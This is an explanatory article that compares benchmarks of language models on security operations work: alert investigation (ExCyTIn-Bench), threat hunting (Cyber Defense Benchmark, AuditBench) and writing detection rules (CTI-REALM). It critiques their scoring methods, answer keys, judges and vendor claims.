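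Suppose one alert is for a phishing email sent to an employee, and another is for a sign-in to a server with that employee's account from an unfamiliar IP address. The question might include the email's sender and link, and the model would have to find the IP address from which the intruder later signed in. To do that, it must first find out which employee received the email and then look up the sign-ins to that employee's account.

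This method gives each question a definite answer with little human work, and other organisations could apply it to their own alerts. It produced 7,542 questions, of which 589 form the test. An attack with many alerts offers many more pairs, so one attack yielded 4,624 questions and another only 16. Wu and colleagues therefore took at most 100 test questions from any attack.

Most of the routes are short. In 459 of the 589 questions, the answer belongs to the start alert or to an alert that shares an entity with it, as in the phishing example. Only 32 questions have a route with three or more links between alerts.

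### Partial credit along the route

The model sends queries in SQL, a standard database language, and can take up to 25 turns. Nobody tells it which columns the tables have, so it has to explore them first. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1. If the answer is wrong, the scoring program checks whether it contains any of the earlier findings in the reference solution:

reward = sum of 0.4^*k* over the earlier findings in the answer

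Here *k* is the number of steps between a finding and the final answer. In the phishing example, a model that names the right account but the wrong address earns 0.4. In a three-step solution, the first finding would be worth 0.16 and the second 0.4, so a wrong answer that contained both would earn 0.56. A wrong answer earns less than 0.67 however long the solution is.

The program looks for these findings only in the submitted answer, so a model that found the right account but left it out gets no credit for it. A model can earn full credit by reaching the right answer through a different route from the reference solution. In one run, GPT-4o searched two email tables that the reference solution did not use and still found the account identifier it needed. If its last step had failed, its findings in those tables would have earned nothing, because the program gives partial credit only for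 findings on the reference route.

GPT-4o also serves as the LLM judge, since many models ignored the required answer format. The judge is lenient and gives full credit if a model names two accounts and one is right, because security experts told Wu and colleagues that narrowing the search to two would still help an analyst. The researchers reviewed 132 graded answers by hand and agreed with every grade, which suggests an error rate of no more than 2 or 3%.

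### ExCyTIn-Bench scores from 2024 to late 2025

The first 13 models in the results, released between May 2024 and April 2025, earned an average reward of 0.249. The best of them, o4-mini, earned 0.368. Later models have done much better. The table shows the average reward over all 589 questions, along with the attacks on which the best score was highest and lowest.

| Model | All questions | Email fraud (57 questions) | Intrusion with stolen credentials (98 questions) |
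|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.293 | 0.491 | 0.273 |
| o4-mini | 0.368 | 0.568 | 0.362 |
| o3 | 0.456 | 0.632 | 0.443 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 | 0.632 | 0.481 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.582 | 0.779 | 0.506 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 | 0.825 | 0.491 |

The two highest-scoring models came out in late 2025 and both have successors, so the best current models would probably score higher. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 60.6% includes partial credit, so it probably answered a somewhat smaller share of the questions correctly.

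Wu and colleagues think models were unlikely to have seen the questions in training, because the benchmark was new. That is a safe assumption for models from early 2025, but the benchmark has been public since that year, so the assumption gets weaker with each new generation of models.

Some of the improvement may come from better database skills. Across the models, the share of queries that ran successfully correlated with the reward at 0.86. A model that keeps guessing the wrong column names uses up its turns before it can investigate anything. But stronger models tend to be better at both SQL and reasoning, so the correlation doesn't show that poor SQL holds the weaker ones back.

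The harness mattered about as much as a new model generation. With a limit of 15 turns, GPT-4o earned a reward of 0.26 with the basic prompt, 0.354 when the prompt included three worked examples, and 0.390 when it also had rules drawn from practice questions. Letting it try up to three times and keeping the best attempt raised the reward to 0.563, but this requires a scorer that already knows the answer, which analysts don't have.

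### How much the existing alerts help

An attack that set off hundreds of alerts is one that the security products have already noticed. To see how models would cope without that help, Wu and colleagues removed the alerts from the database. They also tried the opposite, keeping only the alerts, and repeated each test on a continuous 44-day log of 14.3 million rows. All these rewards are for GPT-4o:

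| Contents of the database | Logs for one attack | All 44 days |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs and alerts | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

GPT-4o did best when it had only the alerts, partly because the questions were written so that every answer comes from an alert, where the model can often read it. GPT-4o-mini's reward rose from 0.165 to 0.290 when the prompt advised it to refer to the alert tables. ExCyTIn-Bench therefore mainly tests how well a model follows up on alerts, which takes up a large part of an analyst's day. The setting with only raw logs is closer to threat hunting, and GPT-4o's reward there was about a fifth lower than when it had both logs and alerts.

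The raw logs also seem to make the task harder, unlike the extra data in CyberSOCEval's malware reports. In CyberSOCEval the model received the whole report at once, while in ExCyTIn-Bench it can use up its limited turns searching the wrong tables.

### The Cyber Defense Benchmark: a search without a question

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives the model no question to answer. It uses 106 attack procedures from Security-Datasets, a public collection of logs recorded during attacks. A simulator combines these Windows recordings into longer campaigns, shifts the times and disguises the names, so that a model can't simply recall the public files. Each campaign contains 75,000 to 135,000 log records.

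The model works as an agent, which means it acts in repeated steps and decides each one itself. It searches the records with SQL and submits the exact time of every event it considers malicious. Chona and colleagues say it gets no hints, but *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, an article from the security conference Black Hat MEA, mentions a threat briefing and a limit of 50 queries per hunt. Even with a briefing, the agent does not know how many malicious events there are.

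In the first results, from April 2026, five models hunted through 26 campaigns. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged an average of only 3.8% of the malicious events, and no model found all of them in any run. To pass, a model needed at least 50% recall on every ATT&CK tactic, which Chona and colleagues regard as the minimum for letting a model work unsupervised in a SOC. Opus 4.6 reached 50% on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models didn't reach it on any.

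Simbian then extended the test to 11 models and more than 880 runs. Again none passed. Opus 4.6 stayed in first place, ahead even of the newer Opus 4.7. Black Hat MEA gives these figures for three of the models:

| Model | Coverage | Malicious events flagged | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.46 | 4.49% | $17.98 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 2.24% | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not given | 1.44% | $0.19 |

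*AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often ended the hunt early because they judged it complete. Part of this failure may be easy to fix with a harness that prompts the model to keep looking.

### How 3.8% of events can go with half of a tactic

A model that flags 3.8% of malicious events seems unable to reach 50% recall on five tactics. If recall on a tactic meant the share of that tactic's events that the model flagged, the overall figure would be a weighted average of the tactic scores, so it could not be lower than the lowest of them. Jacobs reports that Opus 4.6 scored 63% on its strongest tactic, Resource Development (preparing tools and accounts for an attack), and only 25% on Collection (gathering the data to steal). Scores like these could hardly average 4.49%.

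The tactic scores must therefore count something larger than single events. Most likely, a model gets credit for an attack procedure once it flags one or a few of the events it caused. Suppose a campaign has 20 procedures that left 100 events each. A model that flags eight events from each of ten procedures has found 4% of the events (80 of 2,000) but half of the procedures.

Both numbers are useful to a defender. One correctly flagged event can be enough to start an investigation, so the coverage of 0.46 better indicates whether Opus 4.6 would notice an attack. The defender needs to know every machine and account the attacker touched to clean up afterwards, and a model that lists 4% of the events leaves most of that work undone.

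News reports have mixed the two up. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* describes the 46% as the model's average success and adds that a pass required 50%, which makes it look as if Opus 4.6 missed by four percentage points. The pass mark applies to each tactic separately, and in the first results the model fell short on eight of the 13. In the same article, Simbian's chief executive gives 4.49% as the best model's score.

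Both figures also leave out false alarms, so an agent that flagged every record in the database would have perfect recall and pass. These models evidently didn't do that, but a SOC would need to know their precision before using them. Scores for human analysts on the same campaigns would also help, because 50% on every tactic may be hard for people too.

### Labels that come from detection rules

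Chona and colleagues derived the answer key from Sigma rules, so what counts as malicious depends largely on what the rules match. A rule as broad as Günal's for `at` would also label an administrator's routine job as an attack. More seriously, the key omits any attacker activity that no rule covers, unless the researchers added it by hand. A model that found the omitted activity would get no credit.

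Threat hunters look for intrusions that existing rules have missed, and an answer key made from rules cannot measure how well a model does this. A simple program that ran the same rules over the logs would find every labelled event and outscore all 11 models, probably at almost no cost. The low scores are therefore less worrying than they look for a SOC that already runs such rules, but they also give it little evidence about whether a model would find anything new.

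Labeling with rules still makes sense because rules treat every record alike and need no LLM judge, and nobody could label 100,000 records by hand for each campaign. The low scores are also evidence that the test doesn't mostly reward memory of published rules. Models have very probably seen the public Sigma collection in training, yet they flagged fewer than one in twenty of the events.

### What Simbian gains from the result

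Simbian sells AI agents for SOC work and threat hunting, so it benefits commercially from a result in which bare models fail. In its press release, Simbian concludes that models fail at defence unless they have a sophisticated harness. Its chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, who is one of the paper's three authors, says the company has reached 95% accuracy in customers' live environments with some of these techniques.

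The 95% cannot be compared with the benchmark scores. Simbian didn't say in the release what it counted as a correct result or who checked it. When attacks are rare, a program can also have high accuracy without detecting any of them. In the SOC that Dhananjeyan and U cite, where 0.01% of alerts came from true attacks, a program that dismissed every alert would be 99.99% accurate. Running Simbian's own harness on the same campaigns would give a comparable score, but the release doesn't include one.

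Simbian's general point about harnesses is plausible. Simbian ran the models in a simple loop of reasoning, making a query and reading the result. ExCyTIn-Bench shows that better instructions alone can raise a model's reward by half. But a buyer could therefore get some of the benefit by writing better instructions instead of buying a product.

The release also claims that the benchmark is the first to use real attack telemetry in an investigation by agents, but ExCyTIn-Bench did this in 2025. Simbian had also advertised an earlier leaderboard, which tested models on investigating alerts from 100 attack scenarios, as an industry first.

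A fixed program computes the scores, and Chona and colleagues offer the full benchmark and the hunt records on request. It is therefore still reasonable to accept that the models of April 2026, in a basic loop, flagged few of the events. But Simbian has given little evidence that its harness would have done much better.

### AuditBench and the opposite error

In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues at the University of Chicago, Google and the University of California, Berkeley test models on similar work with a different kind of answer key. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios, of which 36 contain an attack and 15 contain only harmless activity, such as installing software, managing files or browsing the web.

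The researchers recorded 25 of the scenarios themselves on Windows and Linux machines and noted when they carried out each step. The other 26 come from OpTC, a large public set of logs from DARPA, the US defence research agency. OpTC also includes a timeline of the attacks. The labels are therefore based on what the attackers did, whether or not any detection rule would have matched it.

AuditBench has four tasks. In the first, the model receives an alert with the related logs and decides whether it is a real attack or a false alarm. In the others, it looks for one kind of activity:

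- **Persistence:** the model names the ATT&CK technique and gives the time when the attacker set it up.
- **Lateral movement** (going from one machine to another): it gives the time of the connection and identifies the machine the attacker reached.
- **Exfiltration** (copying data out of the organisation): it names the stolen file and gives the time.

Anand and colleagues measure the true positive rate (recall) and the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a model reports as attacks. On exfiltration, several of the five models tested had a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate. On the other tasks, the models often reported harmless activity as an attack, commonly because of unusual file or program names or large bursts of activity. When a model recognised a real attack, its explanation was usually accurate.

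In Simbian's Cyber Defense Benchmark, by contrast, the models missed almost everything. The difference probably comes from what the models had to search. Simbian's benchmark requires an agent to pick events out of 100,000 records with a limited number of queries, and the agent never looks at most of them. AuditBench gives the model a short stretch of logs and tells it what to look for. A model that expects an attack in a small set of logs can easily mistake unusual activity for one.

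False alarms are the greater concern in everyday use, and AuditBench is too small to show whether any model raises few enough of them. A model that raised none in the 15 harmless scenarios could still have a false alarm rate as high as about 18%. Axelsson's example needed a rate of one in 100,000, although that was for single log records, not whole scenarios.

On AuditBench, smaller models sometimes matched or beat larger ones on both rates. For some models, results improved on every task when the log was reduced to lines showing which program did what to which object. This compact format shrank one recording from 1.8 million lines to about 3,200. Other models did not benefit in the same way, and a new prompt could help one model while making another worse. Anand and colleagues therefore warn against using the benchmark to compare models head to head without trying several prompts and formats.

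### What a question gives away

A question such as "From which address did the intruder sign in?" reveals that there was an intruder, what kind of answer to look for, and when the model can stop searching. Many ExCyTIn-Bench questions also include the time of the attack, which Wu and colleagues think is why GPT-4o's reward fell so little when it had to search all 44 days of logs. In an open search, the agent has to work all of this out itself.

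The scores on ExCyTIn-Bench and the Cyber Defense Benchmark do not show how much having a question helps a model search logs. Opus 4.5 earned its reward of 0.606 on ExCyTIn-Bench by finding single facts, whereas its successor, Opus 4.6, had to find every malicious event in the Cyber Defense Benchmark and flagged 3.8% of events. Opus 4.6's coverage of 0.46 is a fairer comparison and makes the gap much smaller, but the logs, harnesses and answer keys also differ. Isolating the effect of the question would require giving the same model the same logs with and without one, which neither group of researchers did.

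Other tests also give the model somewhere to start. In Splunk's Boss of the SOC, a competition for analysts that *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses to test models, the model answers questions about the logs, and in CTI-REALM it gets a threat report. The newest results come from a benchmark of both attack and defence that Yang and Karbasi (2026) released in December 2026 in *Sec-ACE*. Both are researchers at Cisco, which sells security products. The defensive part has 37 investigations with 325 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 76.6%, according to Antipov (2026) in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*. The best models scored only 64.3% on hunting for threats in Windows telemetry, even with questions to guide them.

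## Writing detection rules from threat reports: CTI-REALM

The log-search tests end once the model has found the attacker's traces. A detection engineer also has to write a rule that will raise an alert if the attack happens again. CTI-REALM, which Microsoft released in March 2026, tests models on this step. An agent reads threat reports, explores logs that contain a staged attack, and submits a Sigma rule and a KQL query to detect it.

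Chakraborty and colleagues tested 16 model configurations, and the best earned a reward of 0.637. But the reward combines the quality of the rule with credit for how the agent worked, so a model with a higher reward doesn't always write a better rule.

### What the agent has to work with

The researchers started from 37 public threat reports and detection references from Microsoft, Datadog, Palo Alto Networks and Splunk. They chose attacks that they could reproduce accurately and write a rule for. For several of these, they adapted scripts from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack tests sorted by ATT&CK technique.

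They then carried out the attacks in an isolated Azure tenant against three kinds of target: ordinary Linux machines, Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS), and Azure's own cloud services and accounts. AKS is Microsoft's hosted version of Kubernetes, which is software for running applications across many machines. Microsoft's monitoring tools recorded the attacks in 12 log sources, each covering one to three days and including harmless background activity. Before using the logs, the researchers removed personal information and revealing details such as the names of resource groups.

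The full test has 50 tasks, of which 25 are on Linux, 17 on AKS and 8 in the cloud. An easy task involves a single action, such as scheduling a command with `at`. One hard task concerns a Microsoft feature that lets an administrator place accounts in a container that most other administrators cannot change. An intruder with enough privileges could use this feature to keep an account from being disabled. The rule has to detect someone creating such a container and then adding accounts to it, so it must connect separate events.

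For each task, the agent receives a short description of what to detect and an instruction to find a relevant report. It has eight tools:

- two that list and fetch threat reports
- three that list the log tables, show a table's columns and run KQL queries
- one that looks up ATT&CK techniques
- one that searches existing Sigma rules
- one that submits the answer

A task ends after 70 messages at most. Every model ran in the same harness, a simple loop like the one Simbian used.

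### How the reward adds up

The reward has five parts, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Part | Weight | What earns credit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report analysis | 0.125 | finding a relevant report and explaining why it is relevant | LLM judge |
| Technique mapping | 0.075 | naming the right ATT&CK techniques | Jaccard similarity |
| Data sources | 0.10 | examining the right log tables | Jaccard similarity |
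| Query execution | 0.05 | running at least two successful queries | all or nothing |
| Detection quality | 0.65 | the final KQL query and Sigma rule | F1 for the query, LLM judge for the rule |

Suppose an agent scores 0.8 for report analysis, 0.5 for techniques, 1 for data sources, 1 for query execution and 0.4 for detection quality. Its reward is:

0.125 × 0.8 + 0.075 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.5475

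The first four parts, which grade the process, account for 0.2875 of this, slightly more than half. An agent that did all four perfectly would score 0.35 even if its rule detected nothing, almost as much as the total score of the lowest-scoring model tested, o4-mini (0.360).

Chakraborty and colleagues give credit for the process partly so that developers can use the test to train models. An agent that earned no points until it wrote a good rule would get very little feedback from its early attempts. A security team can also use the separate scores to see where a model goes wrong. But for a buyer who wants working rules, the detection score is the one to check first.

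The measure for data sources can also penalise sensible behaviour. If the answer key lists one table and the agent looks at that table and two others, its Jaccard similarity is only 1/3, though an analyst who doesn't know the logs would also look at extra tables. This had little effect on the rankings, because every model averaged between 0.78 and 0.88 on this part.

### The answer key is also a rule

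A program scores the KQL query by comparing each row the query returns with a set of text patterns. A row counts as malicious if it matches all of them. In one task, the attacker reads the clipboard, and the patterns match any row in which one of three clipboard programs was started from one of three common shells. If a harmless script on the same machine copied text, the resulting row would count as malicious too.

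The program therefore measures how closely the agent's query agrees with a rule the researchers wrote. The Cyber Defense Benchmark, whose answer key comes from Sigma rules, has a similar weakness. This weakness matters less in CTI-REALM because the agent knows which behaviour to look for and the researchers wrote each answer key for one staged attack. But a query could still get a perfect F1 score and raise many false alarms on a network where people often use clipboard programs from the shell. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their logs don't reproduce the volume of a production SOC.

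It is less clear how the program calculates recall. According to the paper's appendix, it computes precision, recall and F1 "across all returned rows". Those rows are enough to calculate precision, but recall also depends on how many malicious rows the query missed. If the program used only returned rows, any query that found at least one malicious row would have a recall of 1. A query that returned one of 50 malicious rows and no harmless ones would then get a perfect F1.

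The published run on the `at` task suggests that the program counts missed events in some way. The agent's final query returned ten rows and got an F1 of 0.35. If recall were fixed at 1, two correct rows would give 0.33 and three would give 0.46, so no number of correct rows would give 0.35. Three correct rows would give 0.35 if there were seven events to find in the logs. This is only one example, though, and a clear account of recall would be useful because the query's F1 makes up about half of the total reward.

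### A rule that misses its own attack

In the same run, Claude Opus 4.6 found three forms of the attack in the logs: commands piped to `at`, commands that `at` read from a file, and commands that used a wrapper program. It earned full marks for techniques, data sources and query execution, and about 0.9 for report analysis. But its detection quality was only 0.41, based on the query's F1 of 0.35 and a grade of 0.61 for the Sigma rule. These figures imply that the F1 makes up a little over three-quarters of the detection quality score.

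The F1 may be low partly because the answer key for this task includes only runs of `at` with a command piped to it. Opus 4.6's query returned all runs of `at`, as Günal's public rule does. The extra rows probably counted as false positives, although a defender might prefer the broader query.

The Sigma rule has a more serious problem. Its main conditions are:

```
Image|endswith: '/at'
CommandLine|contains|any: ['| at ','at -f','-c at']
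```

In Sigma, a log record must satisfy both lines to match. When someone pipes a command to `at`, the pipe symbol never appears in the command line of `at`. The log records something like `at now + 3 minutes`, which satisfies the first line but not the second. According to its title, the rule detects commands piped to `at`, but it would miss them and catch mainly commands that `at` reads from a file.

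The LLM judge still gave the rule 0.61. Syntax makes up a quarter of this grade, and the rest is the judge's assessment of whether the rule is specific enough and would work in production. A better, more direct test would be to convert the Sigma rule to KQL, run it on the logs and calculate its F1, as CTI-REALM does for the query.

The published total for this run is also wrong. The five parts add up to 0.602, but the paper gives 0.552. The difference equals the weight of query execution, so the total probably leaves that part out. In the main results, the leading models' parts do add up to their totals.

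### Results for 16 configurations

The table shows the results on all 50 tasks. "High", "medium" and "low" refer to how much the model reasons before it acts. The process column combines the first four parts of the reward.

| Model | Reward | 95% interval | Process (maximum 0.35) | Detection (maximum 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 0.637 | 0.562–0.712 | 0.266 | 0.372 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.556–0.692 | 0.287 | 0.337 |
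| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.521–0.653 | 0.278 | 0.310 |
| GPT-5, medium | 0.572 | 0.504–0.640 | 0.235 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 0.572 | 0.506–0.637 | 0.226 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5, high | 0.563 | 0.497–0.629 | 0.230 | 0.333 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 0.551 | 0.478–0.625 | 0.232 | 0.319 |
| GPT-5, low | 0.541 | 0.478–0.605 | 0.204 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.1, medium | 0.513 | 0.453–0.574 | 0.244 | 0.269 |
| GPT-5.1, high | 0.495 | 0.420–0.570 | 0.238 | 0.256 |
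| GPT-5.2, low | 0.490 | 0.440–0.540 | 0.221 | 0.269 |
| o3 | 0.471 | 0.414–0.527 | 0.204 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.451 | 0.392–0.509 | 0.188 | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.419 | 0.371–0.466 | 0.193 | 0.225 |
| GPT-5.1, low | 0.373 | 0.331–0.415 | 0.194 | 0.179 |
| o4-mini | 0.360 | 0.312–0.408 | 0.167 | 0.193 |

Many of these differences could be due to chance. The interval for Opus 4.6 includes the scores of the next five configurations. The 16 configurations form 120 pairs, and 71 of these differ significantly at the usual 5% level. But with so many comparisons, about six would appear significant even if all the models were equally good. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, and only 34 differences remained significant. CTI-REALM can separate strong models from weak ones, but it can't reliably rank the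 leaders.

The top two models scored even closer together on a subset of 25 tasks that the researchers ran three times. Opus 4.6 averaged 0.613 and Opus 4.5 averaged 0.612. Both models' rewards ranged from 0 to more than 0.94 across tasks.

A formatting failure seems a more likely cause of the zeros than the one Chakraborty and colleagues suggest, which is that the Claude models take bigger risks. The current version of their scoring program gives an answer it cannot read zero on every part, while an agent that looked at the right table but wrote a useless rule would still earn something for data sources. They base their explanation on GPT-5 at medium reasoning, which never scored below 0.24, but GPT-5.2 also had at least one zero.

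Across all models, the average reward was much lower in the cloud (0.282) than on Linux (0.585) or AKS (0.517). The cloud figure is below the 0.35 that an agent can earn for the process alone. If the models earned their usual process score of about 0.23 on these tasks, their rules added only about 0.06 out of a possible 0.65.

Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the low cloud scores to attacks with several steps that leave traces in different logs. This is plausible, but all eight cloud tasks are hard, while many Linux tasks are easy. The averages therefore can't show whether models struggle with cloud logs or with complicated attacks on any platform. Adding some easy cloud tasks would help separate the two explanations.

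The evidence that too much reasoning lowers scores is weaker than the researchers suggest. In all three generations of GPT-5, medium reasoning scored higher than high reasoning, which they interpret as a sign of overthinking. But the differences were only 0.009 to 0.020, less than the standard error of any of the six scores. The *CTI-REALM Transparency Document* from Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that run on the UK AI Security Institute's software, seems to describe an earlier round of results, and it lists GPT-5 at high reasoning as one of the two strongest GPT configurations, with a score of 0.574. The advantage of medium over low reasoning is clearer for GPT-5.1 (0.513 against 0.373), but it doesn't show that a model can reason too much.

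### Equally good rules, different rewards

Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5 at medium reasoning by 0.052, yet both earned 0.337 for detection. The whole difference came from the process:

| Part | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, medium | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report analysis | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.024 |
| Technique mapping | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.002 |
| Data sources | 0.85 | 0.86 | −0.001 |
| Query execution | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.027 |

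About half of the lead came from query execution, which gives credit for running at least two successful queries. Opus 4.5 got this credit on 92% of the tasks and GPT-5 on 38%, although both averaged 32 steps per task. GPT-4.1 got it on only one of 50 tasks. That is surprisingly low for a model that averaged 21 steps, so the check may be stricter than described.

The query execution score doesn't predict the quality of the final rule very well. GPT-5's score rose from 0.22 at low reasoning to 0.38 at medium and 0.40 at high, but its detection score stayed almost the same. o3 scored 0.68 for query execution but wrote worse rules than GPT-5 did at any reasoning setting. Refining a query is good practice, but it helps a defender only if it improves the final rule.

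The other half came from report analysis, where an agent earns full credit only if it clearly explains why the report it found matters. A model that read the right report and used it well would still score lower if it said little about it.

Ranking the models by detection alone changes the order. Opus 4.6 stays first with 0.372, but GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning moves up to second with 0.346, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drops from third to eighth. In their launch post, Chakraborty and colleagues credit the Claude models' lead to stronger use of tools and more repeated querying. That explanation fits the process scores well, but Opus 4.6 is the only Claude model that also leads on the rules themselves.

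The detection scores also support the researchers' recommendation of GPT-5 at low reasoning as good value. It matched Opus 4.5's detection score using about 179,000 tokens per task, compared with about 442,000 for Opus 4.5. The saving in money depends on each company's prices.

### What happens without the threat reports

CTI-REALM is meant to test whether an agent can turn threat intelligence into a detection rule. To check that agents use the threat reports, Chakraborty and colleagues removed the two tools for finding and reading them and reran five models on the 25-task subset. All five scored lower, by 0.077 to 0.150, and the researchers concluded that reports are essential for writing good rules.

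Most of this loss was automatic, because an agent that can't open any report gets zero for report analysis, which is worth up to 0.125. The paper gives the change in each of the other parts, and subtracting these from the total change leaves the loss from report analysis. A minus sign means the agent did better without the reports.

| Model | Total loss | Report analysis | Other process parts | Detection |
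|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.077 | 0.102 | −0.032 | 0.007 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.150 | 0.110 | 0.001 | 0.039 |
| GPT-5, medium | 0.134 | 0.087 | 0.001 | 0.046 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 0.078 | 0.076 | −0.012 | 0.013 |
| GPT-5.1, medium | 0.117 | 0.095 | −0.004 | 0.026 |

Report analysis accounts for about two-thirds of GPT-5's drop in score and nearly all of GPT-5.2's. Opus 4.6 lost more on report analysis than it lost overall, because it did slightly better on the other parts combined. Before weighting, detection quality fell by only 0.01 to 0.07. Drops that small on 25 tasks could easily be chance, although none of the five models improved.

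The launch post says that removing the tools affected the final rule more than the earlier steps, which is true only if report analysis is left out. The paper's conclusion puts the benefit of the tools at 0.019 to 0.038, almost exactly a quarter of the losses in its results table, so these figures may come from an earlier way of calculating the score.

The reports probably matter so little because the task description already contains what the agent needs. The description for the `at` task includes the instruction to look for shell commands piped to `at`. A model that knows Linux can write a query from that instruction alone. In real work, an analyst may have a ten-page report and must first decide which behaviours in it are worth a rule. The test would measure this skill much better if the task description named the report but not the behaviour.

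The experiment also left the instructions unchanged, so the agents still had to look for a report they could no longer open, and some may have wasted steps on this. Without the reports, the agents also looked up ATT&CK techniques more often, which may explain why all five scored higher on technique mapping.

### Written advice for a smaller model

In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5-Mini three human-written files containing a recommended order of work, tips for using each tool (such as checking a table's column names before writing a query), and templates for rules and queries. This advice raised GPT-5-Mini's reward on the 25 tasks from 0.371 to 0.432, closing a third of its gap to GPT-5 at medium reasoning.

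Its technique mapping score doubled from 0.22 to 0.44, which the launch post gives as the main reason for the improvement. But technique mapping has a small weight in the reward, so this added only about 0.017. Better detection added 0.036, more than half of the total gain of 0.061. The advice therefore seems to have helped with the part that matters most to a defender, though with 25 tasks the total gain is not much larger than the likely error.

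The score for query execution stayed at 0.12. Chakraborty and colleagues tried only one set of advice on one model, which is too little to support their conclusion that writing queries is a built-in ability of the model that advice cannot improve. The score also measures only whether the agent ran two successful queries, not how good those queries were.

### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5-Mini also serves as the LLM judge, grading both report analysis and the Sigma rules. To check its grades, the researchers compared them with human grades on 20 answers from o3:

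| Measure | Report analysis | Sigma rule |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average grade | 0.593 | 0.672 |
| Humans' average grade | 0.698 | 0.673 |
| Average size of the error | 0.145 | 0.073 |
| Correlation with humans | 0.48 | 0.87 |

On Sigma rules, the judge agreed well with the human graders. The humans might also overlook a fault like the one in the `at` rule, so this agreement doesn't prove that the rules work. On report analysis, the judge was stricter than the humans and agreed with them only moderately. With just 20 answers, the true correlation could be from about 0.05 to 0.76.

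Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that the judge's strictness lowers the total reward by only about 0.013, and they don't expect it to change the rankings. It won't if the judge is equally strict with every model, but all 20 answers came from o3, so the check can't show whether the judge gives higher grades to the way some other model explains its choices. Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 0.024 on report analysis, and part of that lead could come from the judge grading the two models differently. There is no sign that the judge favours OpenAI's own models, since it gave its three highest average grades for report analysis to the Claude models.

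Anyone can replace GPT-5-Mini with a different judge. The documentation recommends then repeating the comparison with human grades, because a new judge could change the scores even if the tested models stayed the same.

### Fixes to the code and public answers

Microsoft's results come from the first version of the code. An April 2026 update corrected how the scoring program averages rewards over tasks. The changelog lists no change to how the program scores individual answers. In June, the developers fixed how the program handles unreadable answers and missing answer keys. They also had all tasks share one log database, which cut the running time from hours to minutes.

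These changes seem to have had little effect on the scores. When the developers ran GPT-5 three times on each of two versions, it averaged 0.565 on the April version and 0.549 on the latest one, close to the 0.572 in the main results. GPT-5-Mini averaged 0.396 and 0.402, between its original scores of 0.371 on 25 tasks and 0.451 on all 50.

Contamination is a bigger concern for future results. The tasks, logs, reports and answer keys are free to download from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. This lets other researchers check the work and run the test themselves, but a model trained on these 50 tasks could score very well on them without becoming much better at writing rules for other attacks. Staging new attacks and keeping the answers private would be a safer way to compare models trained after March 2026.

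All the logs also come from Azure and Microsoft's security products. An organisation that uses Amazon's or Google's cloud has different logs and may search them in another query language. Chakraborty and colleagues say the results may not carry over. The use of Microsoft logs makes CTI-REALM more relevant to a security team that already works in Microsoft's products, although the team's own mix of harmless activity will still differ from the benchmark's.

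Microsoft's documents differ on how far a buyer can rely on the results. The launch post says CTI-REALM gives security leaders an objective way to prove that a model improves detection coverage and analysts' output. Inspect Evals says the benchmark is for research only and advises against using it in production environments without further validation. The more cautious description fits the evidence better, because the test didn't measure analysts' output.

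### Scores since March 2026

Microsoft later tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful Anthropic model. According to the updated launch post, Claude models hold the top three places with scores from 0.624 to 0.685. Opus 4.5 scored 0.624 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.637, so the 0.685 must be Mythos Preview's score. It is 0.048 higher than Opus 4.6's score and still within Opus 4.6's interval, though Microsoft (2026) describes the result as a substantial improvement over earlier models.

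The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic released to its partners may do better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes between an early version and a much stronger one from April, and warns that people have confused the two when comparing results. That comparison covered attack skills such as developing exploits, so the April version would not necessarily write better detection rules.

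Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* calls CTI-REALM unsaturated, meaning models still have room to improve. That is true of the total score, at 0.685, but less so of report analysis and query execution, where the best models already scored about 0.9 in the March results. In the same results, Opus 4.6 earned only 57% of the available credit for detection. As of June 2026, the official table still included no newer models.

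## Reproducing software flaws and attacking test networks: CyberGym and the UK cyber ranges

A judge can approve a detection rule that fails to detect the attack it was written for, as happened with the Sigma rule for `at` in CTI-REALM. Tests of flaw finding mostly avoid this problem, because a program can run the model's answer and check the result. The best known of them, CyberGym, asks an agent to trigger old flaws in open-source software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a broader skill with its cyber ranges, simulated company networks that an agent has to take over. In both kinds of test, the best models went from usually failing to usually succeeding in about a year.

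### How a repaired flaw becomes a task

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,507 flaws from 188 projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the video software FFmpeg. All come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has fuzzed important open-source programs since 2016. OSS-Fuzz keeps the input that triggered each flaw and checks whether later versions of the program still crash on it.

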